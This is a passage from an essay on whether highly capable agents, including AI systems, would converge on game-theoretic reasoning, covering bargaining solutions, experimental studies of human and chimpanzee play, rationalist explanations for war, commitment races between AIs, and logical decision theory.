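Earlier thinkers lacked game theory partly because they lacked the mathematics it required. Waldegrave's solution depended on probability theory, which Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat had begun to develop only in 1654. Nash's 1950 proof used a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani had published in 1941. A mathematician also had to think that games were worth a general theory. These facts support the view that knowledge depends on history. A person with Nash's ability born in 1600 would have had to invent several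 branches of mathematics before reaching his theorem.

But this dependence on history is different from needing data. The missing mathematics came from thinking, so an agent that could do centuries of mathematical work by itself might not have to wait for anyone else. The slow discovery of game theory shows that human intelligence was not enough to produce it quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent far better at mathematics than any human.

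Borel and von Neumann's work suggests that people can discover the ideas of game theory once the mathematics exists. They studied many of the same questions and used some of the same concepts, including strategies as complete plans and random choice between strategies. In 1953 *Econometrica* published English translations of Borel's notes, with a commentary by the mathematician Maurice Fréchet that presented Borel as the initiator of the theory. Von Neumann replied that he had developed his ideas before he read Borel's notes, and that there could be no theory of games without the theorem he had proved.

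That theorem was the main difference between them. Borel had found solutions for games in which each player has three or five strategies. He first thought that games with more strategies would not generally have solutions, but by 1927 he regarded the question as open. Von Neumann proved the next year that a solution always exists. Before that proof, two very able people had asked the same question and expected different answers.

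Borel and von Neumann were both European mathematicians with similar training and an interest in parlour games. The overlap in their work is good evidence that people with that background would find game theory, but weaker evidence that a mind with a completely different history would.

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose testing whether a machine can reach insights such as the theory of relativity. A similar test for game theory could use an AI system trained only on texts written before 1913. If the system came up with von Neumann's theorem, this would be evidence that it had not simply learned the theory from people. It would still have learned from human mathematics, so the test would not show what a mind without that training would find.

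### Does intelligence help people play closer to the theory?

Experiments on people can test the more modest claim that those with higher cognitive ability come closer to what game theory predicts. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students a 60-question test of abstract reasoning. They classed students as high or low ability based on whether they scored in the top or bottom half of their session. The students then played ten rounds of a number-guessing game in fixed groups of three. In each round, everyone chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won $6.

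The only equilibrium is for all three players to choose 0. Whoever picks the highest number can't win unless all three pick it, and in that case any of them would do better by choosing a lower number.

In the first round, the high-ability students chose 42.9 on average and the low-ability students chose 43.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap appeared as they learned from the results of each round. By the last round, students in groups of only high-ability players chose 4.3 on average, compared with 8.2 in groups of only low-ability players. In the final two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29 per cent of cases in the high-ability groups, 15 per cent in the mixed groups and 13 per cent in the low-ability groups.

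These results fit Drexler's distinction well. Ability made no detectable difference before the students had any feedback, but it helped them learn from the feedback. The students who reached equilibrium could do so by responding to what the others had done, without knowing a theorem about it. Even so, most of the high-ability groups had not reached equilibrium by the end.

However, a player can win by choosing a number above 0. Suppose one player knows the equilibrium and chooses 0, while the other two choose 20 and 60. The average is 26.7 and the target is 18.7, so the player who chose 20 wins. To do well, a player has to predict how far the others will reason. Gill and Prowse estimated that high-ability students reasoned further ahead when they knew their opponents were also of high ability, while low-ability students didn't adjust to their opponents' ability in this way. When high- and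 low-ability students played in the same groups, their average choices were almost the same, but the high-ability students earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds.

Among the 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable also chose numbers closer to equilibrium. The effect of cognitive ability was about 75 per cent larger.

Experience with strategic reasoning doesn't guarantee equilibrium play either. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the total prize grows, and reasoning backwards from the end implies that the first player should stop at once. Gill and Prowse describe an experiment in which 69 per cent of tournament chess players stopped at the first opportunity, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by other researchers, only 4 per cent did, and none of them were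 grandmasters. Grandmasters reason backwards all the time in chess, so inability probably doesn't explain this result. They may have expected their opponents to continue, which would make continuing the better choice.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Testing whether intelligence helps people choose between equilibria requires games with more than one. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) therefore had people play repeated games within groups. They formed the groups to differ in intelligence but be otherwise very similar. One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12.

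Defecting is always better if they play this game only once. But suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that they will play again, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Someone who keeps cooperating expects 48/(1 − δ) in total. Someone who defects expects 50 now and 25 in every later round, or 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

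48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, or δ ≥ 0.08.

Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even if the chance of another round is only 8 per cent. Defecting every time is also an equilibrium, and players who know the theory still have to coordinate on the better one.

An earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), also reports that the difference in cooperation appeared only with experience. The higher- and lower-intelligence groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 per cent in the higher-intelligence groups and declined in the lower-intelligence ones.

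Proto and colleagues found that intelligence had a strong effect in games where a player could gain immediately by breaking off cooperation but would lose more later. One possible reason is what psychologists call goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people with lower test scores more often ignored a signal to switch from reading letters on one side of a screen to reading those on the other. A player might similarly understand why cooperation earns more in the long run and still take the extra 2 points. If so, intelligence helps partly by enabling players to use knowledge they already have.

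More intelligent people don't always act more as the theory predicts, though. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment with a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who can then send some back. If both players care only about money, the theory predicts that the second player will return nothing, so the first should send nothing, but people with higher IQ scores sent more than people with lower scores.

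Knowing how intelligent the other player is can even make cooperation harder. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, some players of the Prisoner's Dilemma learned their partners' intelligence test scores. This reduced cooperation because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. Participants also played the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same plan but each prefers a different one. When the two plans didn't differ much in value, disclosure disrupted coordination because higher-scoring players tried to force their preferred outcome, so greater ability didn't reliably lead to compatible choices.

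### Chimpanzees and the limits of extrapolation

Chimpanzees can play close to equilibrium even though they cannot know game theory. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play three competitive games similar to matching pennies. Each animal chose between two options on a touchscreen, and the winner of each round got food.

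The researchers also changed the payoffs, which is a stricter test than seeing whether the animals choose each side half the time. In an invented example, suppose the player who wants to match gets 4 pieces of apple for matching on the left and 1 for matching on the right, while the player who wants to mismatch gets the same reward on either side. If the mismatching player picks left with probability *q*, the matching player expects the same reward from either side when 4*q* = 1 − *q*, so in equilibrium the mismatching player should pick left a fifth of the time. The matching player should still pick each side half the time, even though only its rewards have changed.

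The chimpanzees' choices were very close to the equilibrium rates and shifted with the payoffs as game theory predicts. Two groups of humans, who also started without knowing their opponents' payoffs and couldn't talk to each other, came less close. The researchers tentatively suggest that chimpanzees may have kept, or may practise, a specialised ability to adjust to competitors. The results are clear evidence that an animal can act as game theory prescribes without knowing the theory, at least in simple competitive games with a lot of practice. They don't show that chimpanzees could do the same in an unfamiliar negotiation.

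It also shows why extrapolating from people to superintelligence is risky. If general intelligence always brought players closer to equilibrium, the humans would have played closer to it than the chimpanzees. Among people, higher ability went with choices closer to the theory in the number-guessing game but further from it in the trust game, so there is no single trend to extrapolate.

The range of ability in these studies is also narrow. Gill and Prowse's high- and low-ability students all attended the same university and differed by an average of only 7 points on a 60-question test. A superintelligence might work out the equilibrium before the first round, as someone who has studied game theory can, rather than only learn from feedback a little faster than these students did. Humans differ from chimpanzees in this way. Some humans can prove theorems about games, and nobody could have predicted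 that ability by measuring how well chimpanzees play matching pennies.

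## How agents who know the same theory can still make incompatible choices

Suppose two agents can each derive every theorem in a game theory textbook before they start to play. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, argue that these agents could still end up in a fight that both would rather have avoided. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have set out much of the argument. They can grant that the agents would know and use game theory, but they doubt that the agents would therefore make the same choices.

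### Problems posed by nature and problems posed by other agents

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni separates problems posed by nature from problems posed by other agents. Two teams of engineers who want their bridges to stand up face the same physics, so their methods should become more alike as they improve. DiGiovanni puts the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first group. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and lack only a way to ensure that neither cheats. A capable AI might solve this by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other player does the same. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that agents may have to reveal their strategies or source code to make such commitments, which may be impractical. More capable agents would probably be better at overcoming this technical obstacle.

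Bargaining is different because the best method depends on the other party. For example, an agent splitting 100 coins with a stranger might be able to demand either 50 or 60. Every stranger agrees to 50. If the agent demands 60 and the stranger doesn't back down, both get nothing. Demanding 60 therefore earns more on average if more than five in six strangers back down.

An agent that has learned to bargain where nine in ten strangers back down will demand 60 coins, because it expects to get 54 on average. An agent from a place where only half back down will demand 50, because it would expect to average only 30 by demanding 60. Each has learned the best demand to make of the strangers it has met. But if two agents that have learned to demand 60 meet, both get nothing.

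A very capable agent would realise that its past opponents might not be typical. To correct for this, it would need another estimate of whom it is likely to meet, and agents may start with different priors about that. DiGiovanni adds that two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or focus on different evidence. They may also have to make important bargaining decisions before they are capable enough for their methods to converge.

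### Two confident drivers in Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers can make incompatible choices even if neither is confident that the other will yield. With the payoffs used earlier, daring is the best response for a driver who thinks the other will probably yield. If each driver thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will yield, both dare and both get 0.

Neither driver has miscalculated. They had to choose without hindsight, and daring was the best choice given what each of them believed. This undercuts the assumption, which DiGiovanni says is common, that very smart agents would avoid conflict because some other outcome would, in hindsight, have been better for everyone involved.

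A driver might try to do better by thinking about the other driver's beliefs. If she knew that he put her chance of yielding at 60 per cent, she would expect him to dare, and she would yield. But if he reasoned the same way about her, both would yield, and each would have done better by daring. Thinking one step further reverses the answer again. The drivers' reasoning can stop only at an equilibrium, and Chicken has three.

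Making the crash worse makes it less likely. If each driver loses *c* points in a crash instead of getting 0, daring is better only when the probability that the other driver yields is above (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*). With a loss of 98 points, a driver would have to be more than 99 per cent sure that the other will yield before daring made sense. Most agents would not be that sure, but DiGiovanni argues that an agent with extreme enough beliefs or preferences could still find the risk worth taking.

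### Choosing among many equilibria

Knowing more game theory can make equilibrium selection harder, because it reveals more equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, almost any feasible average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, and if both players always cooperate, each averages 3. Suppose instead that the row player defects every second round and the column player always cooperates. The row player then averages 3.5 and the column player 1.5. Since 1.5 is still better than 1, patient players will stick to this pattern if both know that any departure from it will lead to permanent defection. The reverse pattern, which favours the column player, is also an equilibrium.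 All three outcomes are Pareto-efficient, but the players disagree about which is best, so they have to agree on a pattern as well as trust each other to follow it.

The same thing happens when players meet only once but can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) cites a theorem by the economist Ehud Kalai and colleagues showing that if these players can also randomise together, any Pareto-efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. Such commitments let players escape mutual defection but don't determine which of the better outcomes they choose.

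In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed rational criteria for picking one equilibrium as the solution of any game. If every capable agent accepted these criteria, they would all expect the same equilibrium and could play it.

Two of these criteria can conflict, as in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag together is better for both, but hunting hares is safer, since a hunter should choose the stag only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will too. In their book, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for both, but in 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that relied on the safer one. Since a leading expert on this question changed his mind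 about which equilibrium is rational, other intelligent agents might also disagree about it.

Economists have also compared Harsanyi and Selten's theory with three rivals in games like the Stag Hunt. All four theories give the same answer for two players, but they generally give four different answers when there are more than two.

A theory that selects a single equilibrium can still select a bad one. Harsanyi and Selten's theory treats players in identical positions identically, so in Chicken it selects the mixed equilibrium, in which the drivers crash a quarter of the time.

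In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they hadn't been able to arrange it. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. A *focal point* is an option like these, which stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. Schelling argued that people can't find focal points by formal deduction alone, any more than they can prove that a joke is funny. They also need evidence about what the other person will notice. The people he asked were from New Haven, where trains to New York run to Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have chosen another place.

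A superintelligent agent could probably predict human focal points very well, because people have written so much about how they think. It might find it harder to predict the focal points of another AI system if it knows nothing about that system's training. The agents could look for a focal point in the mathematics of the game, such as an equal split, but this works best when their positions are symmetric.

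### When two bargaining solutions disagree

Game theorists have proposed several *bargaining solutions*, rules that pick one division from all those the parties could agree on. Suppose Ana and Ben can rent a machine for ten hours if they first agree how to share it. Ana has enough work to use all ten hours, and each hour is worth 1 to her. Ben has only five hours of work, and each hour is worth 2 to him. If we list Ana's payoff first, the possible payoffs fill a region with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (5, 10) and (0, 10). If they can't agree, the payoffs are (0, 0).

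The Pareto-efficient divisions lie on the line from (5, 10) to (10, 0). On this line, if Ana gets *a*, Ben gets 20 − 2*a*.

Nash proposed four conditions for a bargaining solution in 1950:

- The result is Pareto-efficient.
- Players in identical positions get the same.
- The result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each player's payoffs.
- The result doesn't change if the players lose options that they wouldn't have chosen anyway.

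He proved that the only rule that meets all four is to maximise the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. For Ana and Ben, this product is *a*(20 − 2*a*), which is greatest when *a* = 5. The Nash solution is therefore (5, 10), or five hours each.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with a requirement that a player never do worse because the available options have improved in that player's favour. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Ana and Ben could each get at most 10, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving *a* = 20 − 2*a* gives *a* ≈ 6.67, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is about (6.67, 6.67). Ana gets 6 hours and 40 minutes, and Ben gets 3 hours and 20 minutes.

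If Ben had enough work for all ten hours, he could hope for a payoff of 20, and both rules would give them five hours each. Now suppose half of Ben's work falls through. Nash's rule still gives them five hours each, since Ben has only lost the use of hours he wasn't going to get. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives Ben less, because the highest payoff he could hope for has halved while Ana's has stayed the same. Both views are reasonable, and the theorems that derive each rule from a set of conditions don't prove which conditions are right.

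If Ana insists on 6.67 and Ben insists on 10, they need 11 hours and 40 minutes between them, so there is no deal and both get 0. This could happen even if both of them can prove both theorems. Each might be using the rule that favours them, or might sincerely think their own rule is the fair one.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem in AI systems that different companies train separately and then send to negotiate with each other. One of their examples is an uneven version of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

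Three respectable principles lead to different choices here. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach, with 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Maximizing the payoff of whoever gets less favors Stravinsky. Nash's standard, which maximizes the product of the two payoffs, favors tossing a coin to decide which concert they both attend. The coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

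Shared ideas of fairness still help, because they rule out some demands. If the players can have payoffs of either (15, 10) or (1, 11), no impartial principle would support (1, 11). In symmetric games, all impartial principles lead to the same outcome if the players can toss a coin together. According to Stastny and colleagues, the difficulty arises in asymmetric games, where several reasonable answers remain.

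They tested this with learning programs in a repeated version of the concert game, and in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins can only be collected by both players together, which gives the highest combined payoff but benefits one player more. Other coins can be collected by one player alone, to compensate the player who benefits less. Programs that normally learn to cooperate failed to do so when they could disagree about which outcome to aim for. Programs that could switch between several standards of fairness cooperated significantly more, but a program that adapts to its partner's standard is easier to exploit. These programs were simple, so the results show how the problem can arise, but not how often it would arise between far more capable agents.

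### The argument that rational agents would never fight

A common reply is that sufficiently rational agents would never fight, because fighting is wasteful. In a simple example, two countries, North and South, both want territory worth 100. North would win a war with 70 per cent probability, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. North then expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, and South expects 30 − 10 = 20. Any peaceful division that gives North between 60 and 80 is better for both. If the countries agree about who would probably win, they can divide the territory accordingly and avoid the losses of war. People who make this argument add that a theory of rationality that leads agents to predictable waste must be wrong.

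The argument shows that a better deal exists. But North prefers 80 and South prefers to give it 60, so they still have to bargain over the difference. They may also disagree about who would win.

The political scientist James Fearon concluded in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that essentially two mechanisms could stop rational leaders from reaching a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Either each state has private information about its strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or the states can't credibly commit to keeping a deal.

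Private information can make war a reasonable gamble. Suppose North doesn't know whether South is weak or strong. North would win a war against a weak South 90 per cent of the time, and against a strong South half the time. A weak South expects 0 from war and a strong South expects 40. North could offer South 41, which South would accept either way, leaving North with 59. Or North could offer only 1. A weak South would accept, leaving North with 99, but a strong South would fight, leaving North with an expected 40. If North thinks both cases equally likely, it expects 69.5 from the low offer, so it makes that offer and war follows whenever South is strong. South can't prevent this by saying that it is strong, because a weak South would say the same.

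Commitment problems can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant. Clifton gives the example of a country that expects its rival to become much stronger. It might attack now because the rival can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

Fearon also considered prizes that the parties can't divide, such as a holy site. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, he found this explanation less convincing because most disputes involve several issues and the parties could draw lots. Clifton points out that drawing lots also requires commitment, since the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to.

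### Which causes greater capability would remove

Clifton builds on Fearon's work to list the ways agents who maximise their expected payoffs could reach an outcome they all like less than some alternative. He believes the list is complete, although his argument for this is informal.

| Cause of conflict | Would greater capability remove it? |
|---|---|
| Private information | Yes, if the agents can prove what they know and have reason to do so |
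| Inability to commit to a peaceful deal | Yes, if the agents can bind themselves |
| A prize they can't divide or allocate at random | Yes, if they can draw lots and bind themselves to the result |
| Settling on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone | Not necessarily, but Clifton thinks this is unlikely |
| Incompatible commitments and other failures to coordinate | No, although it could make them less likely or less costly |
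| Fear that the other party will punish cooperation | Not necessarily, but Clifton thinks this is implausible |

Capable AI systems might have much better ways to prove things to each other than governments do. An AI could copy itself and let the other party inspect the copy. Two AIs could also jointly build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If an AI had a secret weakness, the copies could examine each other and report back only what the parties needed for a deal. North and South could avoid the war in the earlier example this way, because North would offer 41 once it knew that South was strong.

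Sometimes all agents reveal their strength simply because it can be proved. The strongest agents have good reason to prove how strong they are. Observers then conclude that anyone who stays silent is weaker, so the strongest of the remaining agents want to prove their strength too, and so on. This can fail if the proof would also reveal something an enemy could use, such as the design of a secret weapon.

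Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might still fail to solve these problems. They might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. Competition might make it too risky to take time to build more transparent systems. Even very advanced systems might be so complex that nobody could verify how willing they are to fight without running resource-intensive simulations. Partial progress could also make matters worse, because if threats become more credible but not perfectly so, agents might make more of them and end up carrying more out.

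The fifth cause in the table matters most for agents who share the same theory. Being able to prove and keep commitments doesn't help an agent that has to commit before it knows what the other has committed to. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. This is called a commitment race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* disputes that capable agents would be under any real pressure to hurry.

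The AIs could try to avoid this by promising to withdraw demands that turn out to be incompatible, but each might worry that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so keep its own demand unconditional. Clifton suggests a more elaborate version in which agents whose commitments clash move to a second bargaining procedure, and a third if necessary. This could reduce the risk, but the agents would need compatible procedures.

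All of this assumes that every party would prefer some deal to a fight. A purely spiteful agent, which wants the other to lose, might not. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder spite or a taste for risk would also make conflict more likely, because fewer deals would be better for the agent than fighting. Developers could create such preferences by accident if they select AI systems for beating opponents rather than for doing well, because a system may then benefit from harming an opponent even if it does somewhat worse itself.

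### Yudkowsky's policy for unfair offers

Yudkowsky has proposed a way for agents to handle incompatible demands without rewarding greed. The simplest case is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains that agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory would accept $1, because by the time they see the offer, refusing can only cost them money. A proposer who knows this will offer $1. An agent who follows logical decision theory can take into account that the proposer may have based the offer on a prediction of the agent's response.

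If the agent refused anything under $5, it would get nothing whenever the proposer had a different idea of what was fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, it accepts unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If the proposer demands $6, the agent accepts with slightly less than 5/6 probability, so the proposer expects slightly less than $5. In general, if the agent thinks the other player's fair share is *F* and the other player demands a larger amount *D*, it should accept with a probability just below *F*/*D*. Even a demand for $9 succeeds more than half the time, but no demand above $5 gives the proposer more than $5 on average.

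In the machine example, Ben thinks Ana's fair share is 5. If she demands 6.67, he can accept at most 75 per cent of the time, since 0.75 × 6.67 = 5. If he accepts just under that often, each of them expects just under 5, whereas both would get nothing if he always refused. If Ben demands 10 and Ana thinks 6.67 is fair for him, she can accept at most two thirds of the time. Ben then expects up to 6.67 and Ana up to 3.33. The policy doesn't prevent conflict between people who sincerely disagree about fairness, but it makes conflict much less frequent than always refusing would.

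Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested an earlier version of the idea that didn't depend on chance. He proposed that an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other party also does worse than it would under a fair one. He imagined two agents playing four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with total payoffs of 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would learn to exaggerate their claims. But it could accept (10, 11), where the second agent gets less than 12. Both would then do better than by always defecting, and neither would have gained from a self-serving idea of fairness.

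Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied with a simpler rule in which each party gets what the other thinks it deserves. Ana would get the 5 that Ben thinks is fair for her, and Ben would get the 6.67 that Ana thinks is fair for him. The machine would stand idle for 1 hour and 40 minutes, but neither would do worse than under random refusal, and neither would risk ending up with nothing. Since Ana's claims about fairness affect only Ben's payoff, she can't gain by exaggerating. Another commenter pointed out that she wouldn't lose by it either, so a little spite would be enough to make her understate what Ben deserves. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because any exaggeration lowers the exaggerator's own expected payoff.

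*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the idea with a "fair set" of outcomes in which a player doesn't feel exploited. In his post, Yudkowsky leaves open how an agent should decide what is fair and asks the reader to assume a "magical" solution.

### When other agents follow a different policy

DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for the proposal to demand a fair share and increasingly refuse unfair demands. He argues that it settles matters only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if an agent that adopts it can count on the others to respond in their own best interest. He finds both assumptions implausible.

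The problem with the second assumption is that the Fair Policy works by refusing to adjust to the other party's demands. An agent that sees the advantage of this should expect others to see it too. Another agent might decide that most others will give in to an unconditional high demand, and so commit to one without first finding out whether the other party follows the Fair Policy.

A few agents that give in can be enough to make high demands worthwhile. Suppose Ana will bargain with someone in Ben's position without knowing who. Most such people follow the policy and accept her demand for 6.67 in 74 per cent of cases, so she expects 4.93 from them. She could get 5 from anyone by asking for five hours. If 4 per cent of people always give in, she can expect slightly more than 5 on average from the higher demand, so she should make it. The others could discourage her by accepting only half the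 time. The demand would then be worthwhile only if more than half of the people she might meet always gave in. But half of all honest disagreements about fairness would also end with nothing for anyone. In the discussion of his 2013 post, Yudkowsky said that the penalty for unfair demands has to be large enough that a few exploitable agents don't make such demands worthwhile.

Agents may also refuse to take part in a fair procedure. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which wants paperclips. They could agree to move gradually from their preferred deals towards a compromise, as Yudkowsky suggests. But Clippy declines, because it is confident that Friendly will back down without the agreement and doesn't much mind a conflict. It also expects that Friendly would demand more once a costly conflict was no longer possible. Friendly could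 promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which may be hard. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but says this would need a separate argument.

A commenter suggested that agents could avoid excessive demands without all using the same policy. An agent might read the other's source code and see that it would refuse such a demand, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important. But in response to the first, he said an agent could instead commit to a high demand and expect the other party to see the commitment and adjust. He was also arguing against the strong claim that capable agents would *always* avoid catastrophic conflict.

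Experiments on people offer some support for the optimistic view. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of people divided €12. One person proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some versions, responders could first commit to rejecting anything below a certain amount. If both people care only about money, a responder should commit to rejecting anything below €10, which leaves the proposer €2.

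Responders asked for far less than that, committing to about half of the €12. When both people could commit at the same time, which risked incompatible demands, both tended to commit to an equal split. Almost no money was lost in the later rounds of the games with commitment, whereas people in the ordinary Ultimatum Game kept rejecting low offers.

The participants probably didn't use bargaining theory to reach agreement. Because the proposer gets €2 without a deal and the responder gets nothing, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give the proposer €7 and the responder €5, but they settled near €6 each. They probably avoided conflict because an equal split was an obvious focal point for them. Two AI systems with different origins might not share a focal point.

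DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He doesn't think extreme demands will be the norm, because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of agents and so less risky. He also notes that evolution tends to favour preferences for symmetric kinds of fairness. He has doubts about agents with values very unlike those of humans, since some of these agents might think the chance to exploit others is worth the risk of a fight.

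## Whether more capable agents would replace standard game theory with something else

The bargainers in the last section all accepted standard game theory but disagreed about how to use it. Some supporters of logical decision theory think that far more capable agents would not rely on the standard theory when dealing with each other. Such agents would still know it but would treat it as a special case, much as engineers who know relativity still design bridges with Newton's laws.

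The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma shows what it might be a special case of. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent defects. Then:

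- cooperating pays 3*p*;
- defecting pays 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*.

Cooperating is better when *p* − *q* is more than ⅓. If the other player's choice is independent of the agent's, *p* and *q* are equal and defecting is always better, which is the standard result. Against an exact copy, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so cooperating is better. Against an imperfect copy that makes the same choice with probability *m*, the agent should cooperate if *m* is more than two thirds.

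In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that follows causal decision theory assumes the other player is equally likely to cooperate whether it cooperates or defects itself, so it defects even against a copy. The dispute is about whether those two probabilities should ever differ when the agent's act has no effect on the other player.

### Hofstadter's superrationality

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation between players who need not be copies of each other. They only have to be equally rational and to know this about each other. His argument, which he called superrationality, runs roughly as follows:

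1. The players are in identical positions and have the same information.
2. If reason picks out one choice, it picks out the same choice for both players.
3. The outcome will therefore be mutual cooperation or mutual defection.
4. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, so that is the choice reason picks out.

In Chicken, the same argument leads both drivers to yield. If both yield with the same probability *y*, each driver's expected payoff is 5*y* − 2*y*², which is highest when *y* is 1. Each driver then gets 3, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. A standard game theorist would object that either driver could gain by daring, and a superrational driver would reply that the other would then have dared too.

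The argument depends mostly on its second step, which assumes that reason settles the matter, but very able people have disagreed about this game for decades. An agent that expects to meet a causal reasoner should defect, because the causal reasoner will defect whatever the agent does. The argument also relies on symmetry. When two players value different things, as in the example of Ana and Ben's machine, "make the same choice" doesn't determine how many hours each should get.

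### Newcomb's problem and logical decision theory

Philosophers usually compare these theories using *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

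*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that Nozick saw two apparently valid ways to reason about this. The predictor probably foresaw the agent's choice, so an agent that takes both boxes will probably get only $1,000, while one that takes only the opaque box will probably get the million. On the other hand, the predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box.

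The first argument works even if the predictor isn't very good. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, one-boxers average $1,000,000*a* and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *a*), so one-boxers average more if *a* is more than 0.5005.

Evidential decision theory recommends one box and causal decision theory recommends both. Logical decision theory also recommends one, for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares set out a version of it in 2017 under the name functional decision theory. An agent using it works through these steps:

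1. It treats its decision as the output of a procedure that takes in a description of the situation and returns an act.
2. It looks for other places where the output of that procedure matters, such as a copy of the agent or the predictor's model of it.
3. For each possible output, it works out what would happen if the procedure returned that output in all those places.
4. It chooses the output with the best result.

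In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, so the agent takes one box and can expect it to be full. The agent cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the copy's choice depends on the same procedure. When nothing else depends on the procedure, the agent acts as standard theory prescribes. It defects against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, and it takes both boxes if someone filled them without trying to predict its choice.

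Evidential and logical decision theory lead to different choices when the agent can see the prediction before it acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing the money. An evidential agent that sees the million already knows what the boxes contain, so it would take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out. A logical agent takes only the box with the million, because an agent whose decision procedure chose both boxes would almost never see the million there.

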